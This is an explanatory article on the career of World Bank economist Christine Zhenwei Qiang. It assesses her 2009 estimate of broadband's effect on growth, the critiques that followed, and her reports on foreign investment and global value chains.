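# Christine Zhenwei Qiang: an economist's career at the World Bank

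## Who is Christine Zhenwei Qiang, and what posts has she held?

Christine Zhenwei Qiang is a Chinese economist who joined the World Bank in 1998 and became one of its global directors for digital work. The World Bank lends money and gives policy advice to the governments of developing countries. Qiang first worked there on the economics of information and communication technology (ICT), meaning telephones, computers, the internet and the services that run on them. Her best-known work, a 2009 study of broadband and economic growth, comes from this period, when few people in developing countries had broadband. She then spent years on investment policy and business regulation before returning to the digital field as a director. By 2025 her responsibilities included artificial intelligence.

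Qiang has published as Christine Zhen-Wei Qiang, Christine Zhenwei Qiang and Christine Z. Qiang, and event organisers often shorten her name to Christine Qiang.

### Education

Qiang's first degree was a BA in German language and literature from Shanghai International Studies University, according to the World Economic Forum's *Christine Qiang*, an undated biographical page. She then earned a master's degree in computer science and engineering and a PhD in economics, both from Johns Hopkins University. The World Bank's official biography mentions only the Johns Hopkins degrees. Her biographies give no dates for her degrees and no title for her doctoral dissertation, so it is unclear whether she had finished the PhD when she joined the Bank.

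### How the World Bank is organised

The department where Qiang became known as an economist was at one time part of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), which invests in private companies. The IFC belongs to the World Bank Group but is not, strictly speaking, part of the World Bank. The Bank itself has two parts. The International Development Association (IDA) lends to the poorest countries on easy terms, while the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) lends mainly to middle-income ones. The Group's other two members are an agency that insures foreign investors against political risk and a centre for settling investment disputes.

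Nearly all of Qiang's work concerns what most people call developing countries. The Bank usually calls them "low- and middle-income countries", because it classifies countries by national income per person as low-income, lower-middle-income, upper-middle-income or high-income.

For most of Qiang's time as a manager, the Bank's specialists worked in Global Practices, departments that each bring together the experts in one field, such as transport or digital development, and serve every region of the world. A practice manager runs one unit within a practice. Some units handle a topic worldwide, while others look after the practice's work in a single region, and Qiang has led both kinds. Practice managers work under a director, who heads the whole practice. Directors work under a vice president, who usually oversees several departments. Vice presidents report to managing directors, who report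 to the Bank's president. Before she became a manager, Qiang was a lead economist, a senior expert who may direct research and projects without running a department.

More recently, the Bank has grouped its fields into the People, Planet, Prosperity, Infrastructure and Digital "verticals". Biographies written since then sometimes apply these labels to earlier jobs. The World Bank's *Speaker Bios*, prepared for an event in October 2025, describes Qiang's years as a practice manager as managing "regional and global teams in the Prosperity Vertical" and doesn't name the practices she worked in.

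Her biographies also emphasize flagship reports, which are major recurring publications that a team writes and the Bank issues in its own name. A manager who oversees one chooses its direction and is responsible for its quality, but is not necessarily its author.

### Her posts, from 1998 to 2025

Qiang's biographies give only one year for her employment, 1998. The other dates below are inferences from the history of the Bank's departments, the years of the flagship reports she oversaw, and the names of other people who held the same jobs.

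| Period | Post | Department |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Joins the World Bank Group; first post unknown | Unknown |
| Some years between 2000 and about 2011 | Lead economist, Policy Division | Global ICT Department |
| 2014 or later | Practice manager, investment climate | Trade & Competitiveness |
| Probably around 2017 | Practice manager, investment and competition | Macroeconomics, Trade and Investment |
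| Probably around 2019 | Practice manager, global investment climate | Finance, Competitiveness and Innovation |
| Unknown; probably her last post before the directorship | Practice manager, West and Central Africa | Finance, Competitiveness and Innovation |
| After April 2022, until the 2024 reorganisation | Director | Digital Development |
| From the 2024 reorganisation; still in post in October 2025 | Global director | Digital Transformation vice presidency |

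The Bank has reorganised its digital work so often that department names are a rough guide to dates. *IDA in Focus*, a set of slides by Patchamuthu, the digital vertical's director of strategy and operations, gives the sequence. In 1995 telecommunications shared a unit with energy and mining. The Global ICT Department, as part of the IFC, dates from 2000. In 2011 the Bank brought an ICT department back in-house, and the IFC set up a separate team for telecommunications, media and technology. Qiang therefore joined two years before the Global ICT Department had that name, and her time as its lead economist should fall between 2000 and about 2011.

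Qiang managed the World Bank's flagship series *Information and Communications for Development*, according to *Christine Zhen-Wei Qiang*, an author page from the French development finance institution Proparco. The World Bank's 2025 biography credits her with the 2006 and 2009 editions, though it calls the series the "Global Information and Communications Reports". She also oversaw the Bank's research on ICT policy and its economic effects, and had published more than 20 articles, book chapters and reports by the time of the Proparco page. She led ICT projects in Asian countries and the Bank's policy talks with their governments. The World Economic Forum also lists private investment in telecommunications infrastructure among her subjects.

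Her move away from telecommunications is harder to date. According to the World Economic Forum's page, she went from lead economist to practice manager for investment climate in the Trade & Competitiveness Global Practice. Investment climate is the Bank's term for the laws, regulations and institutions that shape whether firms invest in a country. The Bank introduced Global Practices in a 2014 reorganisation, and Patchamuthu dates the practice that combined transport with ICT to the same year, so she is very unlikely to have held the title earlier. Her post is therefore unclear for roughly three years after 2011. She may have stayed on as lead economist in the reorganised ICT department, or moved to investment work before the Bank had practice managers.

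As practice manager she led teams that advised governments on reforms to attract private investment and connect local firms to foreign markets. She also ran the Impact Program, which worked on how the Bank designs such reforms and how it measures and reports their results.

The official biography lists three undated posts as practice manager, first for West and Central Africa, then for the global investment climate unit, then for investment and competition, followed by the job of lead economist. Since the lead economist post was certainly the earliest of the four, the list most likely runs from latest to earliest, and the table assumes this. The flagship reports offer some support. Qiang oversaw the *Global Investment Competitiveness Report* for 2017/18 and 2019/20, and both editions cover the subject of the two global units, so she probably ran those units in the second half of the 2010s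 and took over the African team afterwards.

The World Economic Forum's page lists the Trade & Competitiveness practice, but the official biography omits it and places the investment climate unit under Finance, Competitiveness and Innovation. Either Qiang led investment climate work twice, with the investment and competition unit in between, or she led it once and the Bank later put the unit under a different practice. If she led it only once, the order of the table would change. Her post in West and Central Africa was the only one that covered a single region, and it was also the furthest from her earlier policy research.

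Qiang returned to the digital field after a vacancy in the director's post. An earlier director, Boutheina Guermazi, ran a department covering broadband and mobile networks, cloud infrastructure, connected devices and the analysis of large datasets, according to *Boutheina Guermazi*, a page from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. On 22 April 2022 Nicole Klingen was acting director. Cheney (2022) reported her views on the Bank's digital work in *How the World Bank's work on digitalization is evolving*, an article for the development news site Devex. Qiang was almost certainly appointed after that date, and probably before the end of 2023, since she oversaw the 2023 edition of the Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report*.

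The field had grown while Qiang was away. Klingen told Cheney that the Bank had widened its view from the ICT sector to digital change in general, and the description of Qiang's new job supports this. Her team advised regulators and designed investment programmes to improve connections, as the old ICT department had done, but it also worked on cybersecurity, data protection and using digital technology to help the environment. Broadband was still the largest unfinished task. Nearly three billion people were offline in 2022, most of them in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and about 260 million fewer women than men had internet access, according to an interview published in July 2023 by the World Bank (2023).

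Guangzhe Chen, the Bank's vice president for infrastructure, gave that interview. Digital development was then one of the fields he oversaw. The World Bank's *Christine Zhenwei Qiang*, a version of her biography from this period, lists her as Director of the Digital Development Global Practice "under the Infrastructure Practice Group".

### The digital vice presidency of 2024

Ajay Banga, the president of the World Bank Group, decided to move digital work out of infrastructure and into a separate vice presidency. Devex's *World Bank embraces digital transformation* reported the plan before the new unit had a head. The digital vertical began in July 2024, and on 30 July Banga announced that its first vice president would be Sangbu Kim, a South Korean who had worked for much of his career on national ICT policy in Seoul before joining the telecommunications operator LG Uplus and then Google.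 The Korea Times' *World Bank leader lauds new Korean vice president for unique experiences* (2024) gave 3 September as the start of his term and noted that no Korean national had held such a senior post at the Bank since the country joined in 1955.

The remit that the World Bank (2024) set out for Kim overlapped heavily with the existing work of Qiang's practice. It covered the foundations of a digital economy, digital and data infrastructure, cybersecurity and data privacy, and online government services. Qiang remained a director, one level below a vice president, as she had been under Chen. But the standing of her field changed, because it no longer shared a vice president with the rest of infrastructure.

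Sources differ on her title after the reorganisation. The official biography calls her Global Director of the Digital Transformation unit. The October 2025 biography calls her Global Director of Digital Foundations, within the Digital Transformation vice presidency. *Every job will be reshaped by AI, says World Bank's Christine Qiang*, an undated GZERO Media interview, uses the looser "Global Director in the World Bank's Digital Vice Presidency". The Bank's Spanish-language page combines two periods, with a headline that calls her a global director in the digital vice presidency and text that still places her under infrastructure. These titles probably all refer to one job, whose official name may have changed, since the duties described are much the same. "Digital Foundations" is the most precise title and comes from the only biography of the period with a firm date. That biography puts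 her in charge of expanding broadband, strengthening digital safeguards and promoting AI and other emerging technologies.

### Her position in 2026

By December 2025 the Bank was already replacing this structure and advertising for new department heads in what it now called the Digital and AI Vertical. One advertisement, *WBG Director, Data and AI*, lists four departments: Access; Applications; Data and AI; and a department for services and digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments). Each head reports directly to the vice president. The Data and AI director would have to build a new department from teams in different parts of the World Bank Group, and would also take charge of cybersecurity. A parallel advertisement, *WBG Director, Digital Access*, assigned connectivity and affordability to a different director. The new plan thus divided the subjects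 listed as Qiang's in her October 2025 biography between at least two directors.

The Data and AI post went to Jonathan Nagao, who previously worked at Amazon, Google and Microsoft (World Bank, *Jonathan Nagao*). Other directors run the digital and AI work by region. Michel Kerf is the director for Latin America and the Caribbean and for Europe and Central Asia (World Bank, *Michel Kerf*), and Mahesh Uttamchandani is the director for East Asia and the Pacific and for South Asia (World Bank, *Mahesh Uttamchandani*).

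Qiang's post in late 2026 is unconfirmed. Her official biography still lists her as Global Director of the Digital Transformation unit, but it is undated, and the Bank's biographies can be out of date, as the Spanish page shows. She may now head one of the remaining departments, or she may have moved to another part of the Bank or left it. Her last post with a firm date is Global Director of Digital Foundations, in October 2025.

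## What did her research on telecommunications and broadband find, and does it hold up?

As an economist in the Bank's ICT department, Qiang studied why governments reformed their telephone industries and whether better communications made countries richer. Her work on the second question began with two surveys of the field that she co-wrote. *The Networking Revolution* (Primo Braga, Kenny and colleagues, 2000), on which she was the third of eight authors, described the opportunities and challenges of computer networks for developing countries. *Information and Communication Technologies and Broad-Based Development* (Grace, Kenny and colleagues, 2001) reviewed the evidence linking telephones and the internet to economic growth. Charles Kenny, her co-author on both, later criticised her broadband estimate.

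Her work on reform was more statistical. In *The Political Economy of Privatization and Competition*, Li, Qiang and Xu (2001) assembled data on telecoms privatisation in 167 countries from 1981 to 1998, and on competition policy in about 50 countries from 1990 to 1998. They found that countries were more likely to reform if they had large financial sectors and many urban consumers, two groups that stood to gain from better telephone service. Governments tended to keep a state monopoly when it was very profitable, or when they had a large budget deficit and could not easily borrow. Democracy gave interest groups more influence and politicians less discretion. The journal version, Li and Xu (2002), does not list Qiang as an author, so her contribution to the final paper is unclear.

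She co-wrote the follow-up article, *Regulatory Reforms in the Telecommunications Sector in Developing Countries* (Li, Qiang and Xu, 2005), which covers 50 developing countries from 1990 to 1998. The working-paper version reports much the same pattern, and also finds that reform was less likely where the existing operator had already invested heavily and so had more to lose.

### The 2009 broadband study

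"Economic Impacts of Broadband" is a chapter in the 2009 edition of *Information and Communications for Development*, the flagship series that Qiang managed. She wrote it with Carlo Rossotto, and Kaoru Kimura contributed. The statistical part draws on an unpublished paper that Qiang wrote alone in 2008.

The chapter begins with earlier research, nearly all of it from rich countries. In the United States, for example, job growth between 1998 and 2002 was 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points higher in communities that got broadband early than in those that got it later. Qiang and Rossotto warned that telecoms companies and government agencies with an interest in promoting broadband had paid for some of the studies. They wanted to estimate broadband's effect on whole economies, including those of developing countries.

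They used a cross-country growth regression, a statistical comparison of countries that relates their average growth to features such as starting income, investment and schooling. The economist Robert Barro had popularised the method in 1991. With rich and developing countries separated, the equation is:

growth = α₀ + α₁ GDP80 + α₂ INV + α₃ BBhigh + α₄ BBlow + α₅ PRIM80 + α₆ SSA + α₇ LAC + μ

Growth here means the average annual growth of real GDP per person from 1980 to 2006. The term α₀ is a constant, and each other α is a coefficient, the number of percentage points of growth associated with one more unit of a variable when the others stay the same. The term μ is the part of growth that the equation leaves unexplained.

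| Variable | Meaning | Coefficient | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP80 | GDP per person in 1980 | –0.100 | 3.86 |
| INV | Average investment as a share of GDP, 1980–2006 | 0.164 | 5.46 |
| BBhigh | Average broadband subscribers per 100 people, high-income countries | 0.121 | 2.87 |
| BBlow | The same, low- and middle-income countries | 0.138 | 1.96 |
| PRIM80 | Primary school enrolment rate in 1980 | 0.001 | 0.18 |
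| SSA | 1 for countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, otherwise 0 | –1.018 | 2.19 |
| LAC | 1 for countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, otherwise 0 | –0.655 | 1.55 |

The t-value is the size of a coefficient divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Economists usually want a t-value of about 2, which corresponds to the 5 percent significance level. The minus signs before some t-values in the chapter's main table are typesetting errors, since the annex gives the t-values as absolute values.

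The full sample had 120 countries, most of them developing, and the broadband regression used 119. The coefficient for rich countries was clearly significant. The one for developing countries was significant only at the 10 percent level, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.28. The two coefficients differ by 0.017, much less than the standard error of either, so the study does not support the common claim that broadband does more for poor countries than for rich ones.

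Qiang and Rossotto ran the same regression for three older technologies. The table below shows the extra annual growth, in percentage points, associated with ten more subscribers or users per 100 people. The t-values are in brackets.

| Technology | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed telephone lines | 0.43 (4.11) | 0.73 (3.18) |
| Mobile phones | 0.60 (4.03) | 0.81 (3.54) |
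| Internet users | 0.77 (3.69) | 1.12 (2.91) |
| Broadband | 1.21 (2.87) | 1.38 (1.96) |

Qiang and Rossotto concluded that broadband seemed to have a larger effect on growth than the other three technologies. But countries with a lot of broadband usually had a lot of telephones too, and the study ran a separate regression for each technology, so the results cannot distinguish their effects. Broadband was also the scarcest of the four. If all four variables partly reflect the same thing, such as general prosperity or good government, the scarcest technology will tend to have the largest coefficient per subscriber.

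An update of the model supports this suspicion. A researcher named Scott reran it in 2012 with 86 countries and data up to 2011, according to Minges (2015) in *Exploring the Relationship between Broadband and Economic Growth*. The broadband estimates hardly changed, at 1.19 points for rich countries and 1.35 for developing ones. The estimate for mobile phones in developing countries, where they had spread very quickly in the meantime, fell from 0.81 to 0.40.

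### How large the estimate is

The coefficient of 0.138 implies that a developing country with ten more broadband subscribers per 100 people than a similar country, on average over the whole period, grows 1.38 percentage points faster a year. If the similar country grows at 2 percent a year, its income per person after 26 years is 1.67 times its starting level. The country with more broadband grows at 3.38 percent, so its income is 2.37 times its starting level, or about 42 percent higher than the other's.

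This is a very large effect. By the same regression, a country would have to raise investment by more than 8 percent of GDP every year to get as much extra growth.

The typical developing country had far fewer than ten broadband subscribers per 100 people. The chapter gives 3.4 for low-income and 3.8 for middle-income countries in 2006. Even these figures look high, since the International Telecommunication Union data that Minges charts show 2.3 fixed subscriptions per 100 people in developing countries in 2007 and 6.6 in 2014. The famous figure therefore extrapolates well beyond most of the data behind it. Qiang and Rossotto recognized part of the problem, and suggested that the result for developing countries was weaker because broadband there had not yet reached a critical mass.

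### Did broadband cause the growth?

The main objection to the study is reverse causality, meaning that economic growth may have led to broadband adoption rather than the other way round. In *Overselling Broadband*, an essay for the Center for Global development, a Washington research organisation, Kenny (2011) noted that the growth rates start in 1980, but most broadband arrived after 2000. A country's average penetration over the period therefore mainly reflects its position in about 2004 or 2005. Kenny thought it more plausible that countries that had grown quickly since 1980 could afford to build broadband sooner.

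Kenny checked this by reversing the order of events. If broadband causes growth, countries with more of it in 2001 should have grown faster afterwards. In 129 countries, he found a weak negative relationship between fixed broadband in 2001 and growth from 2001 to 2006. The result held for broadband in 2003 and growth from 2003 to 2008, in 134 countries. This counts against the 2009 estimate but doesn't refute it. Kenny mentions no adjustment for starting income, which the 2009 regression included, and in those years many poor countries with almost no broadband were growing faster than rich ones.

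Kenny's second argument drew on an earlier study of mobile phones that used a similar model. According to that study, ten more mobile subscriptions per 100 people added an estimated 0.6 percentage points to annual growth in developing countries. Argentina went from about one subscription per 100 people in 1995 to 117, which by that estimate should have added seven points a year. Its growth over the previous 20 years had averaged about 2.4 percent. Qiang's estimate for mobile phones in developing countries is higher and would imply more than nine points.

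Qiang and Rossotto had acknowledged in their annex that the growth model does not explicitly deal with reverse causality, and they reported a Hausman test to check for it. The test compares two estimates of broadband's effect on growth. One comes from the ordinary regression, which is reliable only if growth does not drive broadband. The other replaces actual broadband with a prediction from an "instrument", a variable that is related to broadband but that growth during the period cannot have influenced. If growth is driving broadband, the two estimates should differ. Qiang and Rossotto used each country's initial penetration as the instrument and found no significant difference.

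The test offers little reassurance here. Broadband data begin in 1998, 18 years into the period, and by then countries that had grown quickly could already afford more broadband. The instrument therefore has the same flaw as the variable it replaces. The broadband estimate for developing countries is also so imprecise that a test could easily miss a real difference.

The authors had considered a different model, which would have estimated the supply of and demand for telecoms along with economic output, but it needed annual data, and the records of many developing countries had gaps or errors. They recommended that later researchers divide the period into shorter ones to see whether broadband or growth came first. The chapter's conclusion was less cautious than its annex, and described the benefits as large and robust in both groups of countries. The regression shows that countries with more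 broadband had grown faster, but a government would need more evidence than that to estimate what it would gain by building more.

### How the number spread

In 2010 the Broadband Commission for Digital Development, a body backed by two United Nations agencies, called on governments to provide broadband for all. It told them to expect an average of 1.3 percent more growth in national GDP for every 10 percent increase in broadband penetration. Kenny traced the claim to Qiang's study, and 1.3 is about halfway between her two estimates. A year later the commission published a list of studies and highlighted nine as evidence of broadband's effect on growth. Kenny found that three of the nine had simply reused Qiang's coefficients. Qiang appears to have co-written one of the three, a 2009 paper for an OECD workshop, although Kenny's bibliography garbles her name.

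The commission's wording contains a common mistake, which is to treat ten percentage points as 10 percent. The estimate is for ten more subscribers per 100 people. In a country with four subscribers per 100 people, a 10 percent increase adds only 0.4 of a subscriber, and the coefficient then implies about 0.06 points of growth, not 1.38. The mistake comes from the chapter, which refers to a "10 percent increase" in one place and, correctly, to ten percentage points in another.

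Other writers turned the extra growth into a one-time increase in GDP. In *Inside the ubiquitous broadband-GDP stat* (2011), a blog post about the internet in Africa, oAfrica joked that readers met the claim of a 1.4 percent "boost to GDP" about once a month. A one-time increase of 1.4 percent is much smaller than the 42 percent in the example above. oAfrica also questioned whether an average for 1980 to 2006 could apply to Africa after 2011, and mentioned estimates as low as 0.24 percent.

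That low figure also appears on the Broadband Commission's *Economic Growth* page, which gives a range of 0.24 to 1.50 percent. The low end applies only to Germany. The German study that Minges describes used the growth of penetration rather than its level, so the two ends of the range may not measure the same thing.

Academic authors have made mistakes too. *The economic impact of broadband*, Koutroumpis's study of 35 OECD countries, swaps the two estimates, giving 1.21 for developing countries and 1.38 for developed ones.

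### Later estimates

The best support for Qiang's result comes from rich countries. In *Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth*, Czernich, Falck and colleagues studied OECD members from 1996 to 2007. Their instrument was the size of the telephone and cable television networks that existed before broadband. These networks limited broadband's early spread, and recent growth could not have changed them. They found that a ten-point increase in broadband penetration raised annual growth per person by 0.9 to 1.5 points, a range that includes Qiang's 1.21. Minges gives only 0.65 for their regression without the instrument, which suggests that reverse causality was not inflating the simpler estimate. The method assumes that the old networks affected growth only through broadband, which is hard to prove.

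Koutroumpis also found a positive effect, but in his model new subscribers raise the level of GDP once, and the extra growth stops when the number of subscribers stops rising. He estimated that going from 10 to 20 lines per 100 people raises GDP by 1.40 percent in total. He called this consistent with Qiang and Rossotto's result, but they had estimated a similar gain every year.

Average penetration in his OECD sample rose from 3.8 to 31.3 between 2002 and 2016, and he credits this with a cumulative gain of 4.34 percent, or 0.30 percent a year. Qiang's coefficient for rich countries would imply that by 2016 the same rise was adding about 3.3 points to annual growth, but growth did not increase by anything close to that. Even if broadband did raise incomes, the 2009 estimate is therefore a poor guide to the effect of adding more subscribers.

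Not all later research finds that broadband penetration affects growth. Madden, Mayer and Wu (2016), in *Broadband and economic growth*, found that penetration was statistically insignificant in their preferred model, but that faster connections were associated with more growth. The gain was significant only in six low-income countries with the lowest penetration, and it was short-lived.

The results are especially mixed for developing countries. Among the national studies that Minges reviews, having ten more fixed subscribers per 100 people was associated with about 0.4 percent more GDP in Panama, but researchers found no significant effect in the Philippines or Senegal. Each study used at most 40 quarters of data, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

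In *Identifying the growth effect of internet penetration*, Cai and Wu (2026) used better data to compare Chinese cities from 2005 to 2019. In an ordinary regression, a ten-point increase in the growth of penetration was associated with 0.41 points more growth in GDP per person. The estimate rose to between 1.50 and 2.07 points when they used two instrumental variables, the number of telephones in each city in 1984 and the ruggedness of the land, both combined with the national spread of broadband. They estimated the return on investment in broadband infrastructure at 21 percent a year.

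These figures look close to Qiang's, but they are based on subscribers per 100 households, not per 100 people. They also relate economic growth to growth in penetration, so, as in Koutroumpis's model, a city that stops adding subscribers gets no further boost. The large gap between the two methods' results is another reason for caution. Cities with many telephones in 1984 probably had other advantages, and Cai and Wu controlled for growth in road traffic but could not rule out every other explanation. Still, their evidence that broadband can raise incomes in a developing country is much stronger than the 2009 study's.

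The African evidence has weakened. In 2019 Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen published a study of the undersea cables that brought faster internet to Africa between 2009 and 2012. They compared people living very close to the main fibre-optic lines with people slightly further away, before and after the cables arrived, and found clear gains in employment. They also linked fast internet to brighter lights at night, which economists use as a sign of economic activity.

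Roodman (2024), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, reanalysed Hjort and Poulsen's data. They had counted people as connected if they lived within about 560 metres of a line. But few of the locations in the data were that precise, and most Africans get broadband by wireless, over longer distances. With corrected locations and wider zones that better matched actual coverage, the average gain in employment fell from 3.6 percentage points to about 0.4 or 0.5. The increase in night-time light came mainly from a change of satellite between 2009 and 2010. Roodman's margin of error still includes a gain in employment of almost two points, and neither study measured economic growth directly.

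## What did she work on in trade, investment and competitiveness?

Qiang moved from telecommunications to the Bank's Investment Climate Department in 2011, before her first post as a practice manager, according to a biography in the World Bank's *Helping Countries Integrate into Global Value Chains* (2021). Her new subject was foreign direct investment (FDI), in which a company invests in a business that it owns or controls in another country, for example by building a car factory abroad or buying a foreign bank.

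By 2020 her unit was advising governments in more than 90 countries, according to the World Bank's *Global Investment Competitiveness Report 2019/2020* (2020). The unit worked on business regulation, such as the approvals a firm needs to open, and on competition policy, the rules that stop dominant companies from shutting out rivals. It also advised on which industries foreign investors may enter, how the law protects them, and how a country can attract and retain them.

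Many governments have an agency to attract foreign companies, and the report criticises how these agencies work. It found that 84 percent had five or more "priority" sectors, and that most had duties besides promotion. The Bank advised choosing fewer targets, leaving licensing to a separate body, securing funding for three to five years at a time and hiring people with business experience.

### The Impact Program

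According to her World Economic Forum biography, Qiang ran the Impact Program to improve and measure investment-climate reforms. The biography does not include any of the program's findings.

Such a programme was clearly needed. By 2014 the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group had reviewed the World Bank Group's investment-climate work and judged the reforms successful by the number of laws passed, the time saved on procedures and the savings to companies. The effect on investment, jobs and growth was much less clear. The evaluators also found that the Bank had concentrated on cutting costs for business and had not properly considered how the reforms affected everyone else. A rule that costs a company money may protect its workers or neighbours, so removing it can harm them.

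Outside critics took up this point, including the Bretton Woods Project, a London organisation that monitors the Bank, in its article *What is the social impact of the World Bank's support* (2014). The evaluation covered the whole World Bank Group and came out around the time Qiang became a manager, so its criticism applies more to the field she took over than to her own decisions. It is unclear whether the Impact Program was a response to the evaluation.

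Some kinds of reform have better evidence behind them than others. A later Independent Evaluation Group review, *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, found evidence linking easier customs and border procedures to more trade, and better tax administration to higher compliance. Better contract enforcement was associated with more investment and higher productivity, but the evidence did not show that the particular practices the Bank recommended were responsible.

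### The 2017/2018 report on investors

The first *Global Investment Competitiveness Report* came out in October 2017. Qiang and Peter Kusek, a Bank economist, managed its preparation, according to the acknowledgments in the World Bank's *Global investment competitiveness report 2017/2018* (2018). They also wrote the overview with Anabel Gonzalez, the senior director of their practice, but Qiang did not write any of the chapters.

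The main new evidence was a survey, which *What Investors Want* (Kusek and Silva 2018) describes in detail. The polling company Kantar Public telephoned 754 executives of multinational companies with a business in at least one developing country between February and June 2017. Nearly three-quarters of the companies had their headquarters in rich countries, including 111 in Germany, 80 in Spain and 60 in the United States. Only 8 percent had a business in a low-income country, so the results mostly concern middle-income countries.

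The executives rated a list of factors on a four-point scale, where "critically important" meant that the factor could change the company's decision by itself. Political stability and security ranked first. The legal and regulatory environment ranked second, with 86 percent rating it important or critically important.

Tax breaks and other incentives mattered less. One in five executives considered them critical, and another third important. Among companies looking for cheaper production or a new base for exports, 64 percent rated incentives important or critical, compared with 47 percent of the others. An exporter can often choose between several similar countries, unlike a company that has to be in Brazil to sell to Brazilians.

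About three-quarters of the companies had experienced political disruption to their investments, most often unpredictable officials, changes in regulation or delays in getting permits. Expropriation, the seizure of a company's property by the state, did the most damage. It had happened to 5 percent of the 754 companies, or only about 38, and almost half of these had cancelled or withdrawn an investment as a result.

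Kusek and Silva advised governments to make officials' conduct more predictable, strengthen legal protection for investors and settle complaints before companies leave. In *Global Investment Competitiveness*, a World Bank blog post about the report, Gonzalez also argued against forcing foreign companies to buy from local suppliers. She thought that such rules usually deter investment and that governments should help local firms improve instead. In the survey, 61 percent of companies said that the abilities of local suppliers affected where they invested.

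A survey like this can show which problems are common and what executives say they care about, but not how much investment a reform would bring. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare countries that reformed with similar countries that did not. Executives also lose nothing by calling a factor important, and may hope that a government will act on their answers.

The survey also left out companies that had considered developing countries and stayed away, although a government trying to attract new investors most needs to know those companies' objections. Kusek and Silva acknowledge that the answers emphasized treatment after a company has arrived so heavily partly because the respondents were existing investors. They also tell governments to balance investors' preferences against the public interest, which a survey of investors cannot measure.

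### The 2019/2020 report

Kusek managed the second report under the guidance of Qiang and two other Bank officials, Caroline Freund and William Maloney. Qiang wrote the overview with Kusek but again wrote none of the chapters.

This time the survey was much larger. Between June and November 2019, Kantar Public interviewed more than 2,400 executives of foreign-owned businesses in Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand, Turkey and Vietnam. It interviewed about 250 in each country except Nigeria, where it interviewed 164. The Bank designed the sample to represent the foreign-owned businesses in each country, which it had not tried to do for the 2017 survey.

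The table gives the percentage of executives who rated each factor highly in their parent company's decision to invest. The last column adds the two highest ratings.

| Factor | Critically important | Important or critically important |
|---|---|---|
| Political stability | 49.4 | 84.3 |
| Macroeconomic stability | 49.0 | 84.7 |
| Legal and regulatory environment | 42.0 | 84.1 |
| Talent and skills | 41.5 | 85.0 |
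| Low taxes | 41.3 | 76.8 |
| Market size | 39.3 | 81.9 |
| Physical infrastructure | 38.6 | 79.4 |
| Low labour and input costs | 33.2 | 74.6 |

Qiang and Kusek emphasized that the legal and regulatory environment was among the top three factors, ahead of low taxes. In the "critically important" column, it leads taxes by only 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. In the last column, it leads taxes by about seven points but drops to fourth overall, and skills come first. The two kinds of stability are clearly ahead of the other factors only in the "critically important" column.

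The result for taxes also differs from that in the first report. According to *How Developing Countries Can Get the Most Out of Direct Investment* (2017), the World Bank's press summary of that report, stability and regulation "far outweigh" low tax rates and labour costs. In 2017, low taxes were critical for 28 percent of smaller companies and 14 percent of large ones, well below the 41 percent of 2019. The difference does not prove that taxes had become more important, because the two samples were very different and the first survey's questions were about developing countries in general, while the second's were about one particular country.

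The second report's other main subject was uncertainty about trade and investment policy. Nearly two-thirds of the executives called it important or critical to their decisions. Of the 29 percent who called it critical, about half (about 15 percent of the whole sample) said it had reduced their jobs, productivity or investment in the past year. About a third of those who called it critical reported positive effects, which the overview does not mention.

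The pandemic began before the report came out, so the Bank added a quick online survey in March and April 2020. Only 105 businesses in 26 countries replied, and nearly four in five of them reported lower revenue and profits. According to a note in the report, the results do not represent all developing countries, but the report's list of main messages presents them as findings about "multinational investors in developing countries".

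The report has better evidence on regulation in a chapter about what companies did. Sarah Hebous, Priyanka Kher and Trang Thu Tran, who wrote the chapter, built an index of regulatory risk from sources that included national laws and investment treaties. A country scored well if its lawmaking was open, its laws protected investors against arbitrary treatment, and investors had somewhere to take a dispute. They then examined nearly 28,000 investment projects by more than 14,000 companies in 168 countries from 2014 to 2016.

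In some of their models, a one-point reduction in regulatory risk was associated with a 0.5 to 2 percentage point increase in the likelihood that a company would enter or expand in a country. The models do not rely on executives' opinions, but they still do not isolate the effect of a reform, because countries with predictable laws often have other attractions and three years is a short time to observe changes in the law.

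Another chapter examined who gains from foreign direct investment (FDI). The authors estimated that FDI had raised average manufacturing wages by 32 percent in Ethiopia, 12 percent in Vietnam and 8 percent in Turkey. In services, though, workers with only primary education tended to do worse than similar workers in places with less FDI. Turkey's Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, was 0.35, and the authors calculated that it would have been 0.33 without FDI. The chapter partly answers the evaluators' complaint that the Bank had paid too little attention to people other than investors.

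Qiang and Kusek based their advice on both the survey and these studies. They urged governments to keep their economies open during the pandemic, publish and consult on new rules, and leave officials less room for arbitrary decisions. They advised promotion agencies to focus for the time being on keeping existing investors. The overview also recommended using tax incentives cautiously and improving education and labour policies for workers who might lose out.

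### The book on global value chains

Qiang had a larger part in writing her next major publication, *An Investment Perspective on Global Value Chains* (Qiang, Liu and Steenbergen, 2021). She is listed first on the title page, before Yan Liu and Victor Steenbergen, who were economists in her unit. A global value chain is a production process spread across several countries. One country might make the cloth for a shirt, for example, while another sews it and a third handles design and sales.

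Qiang and colleagues argue that multinational companies drove the growth of these chains over the previous three decades by placing different stages of production in different countries. A developing country can then join an industry without mastering all of it. Local firms may start as suppliers or partners of a multinational, learn from it, and later export or invest abroad themselves. The book's case studies include Kenyan horticulture, Honduran clothing and Malaysian electronics.

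One case is tourism in Mauritius, where the government encouraged local companies to form partnerships with multinationals. Qiang and Liu write in *Foreign direct investment can help global value chain integration*, a blog post about the book, that this helped to double the number of new tourists and triple tourism revenue. If the two figures cover the same period, revenue per tourist rose by about half. But the figures do not show how much of this growth would have happened without the partnerships.

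Vietnam, which the 2019/2020 report covers in more detail, is an example of a country taking on one stage of production. In the 2019 survey, 86 percent of foreign-owned businesses there had parent companies in East Asia and the Pacific. Foreign-owned manufacturers earned 74 percent of their revenue from exports, and foreign-owned businesses overall bought less than half of their inputs locally. Many were evidently importing materials and parts, working on them in Vietnam and exporting the product.

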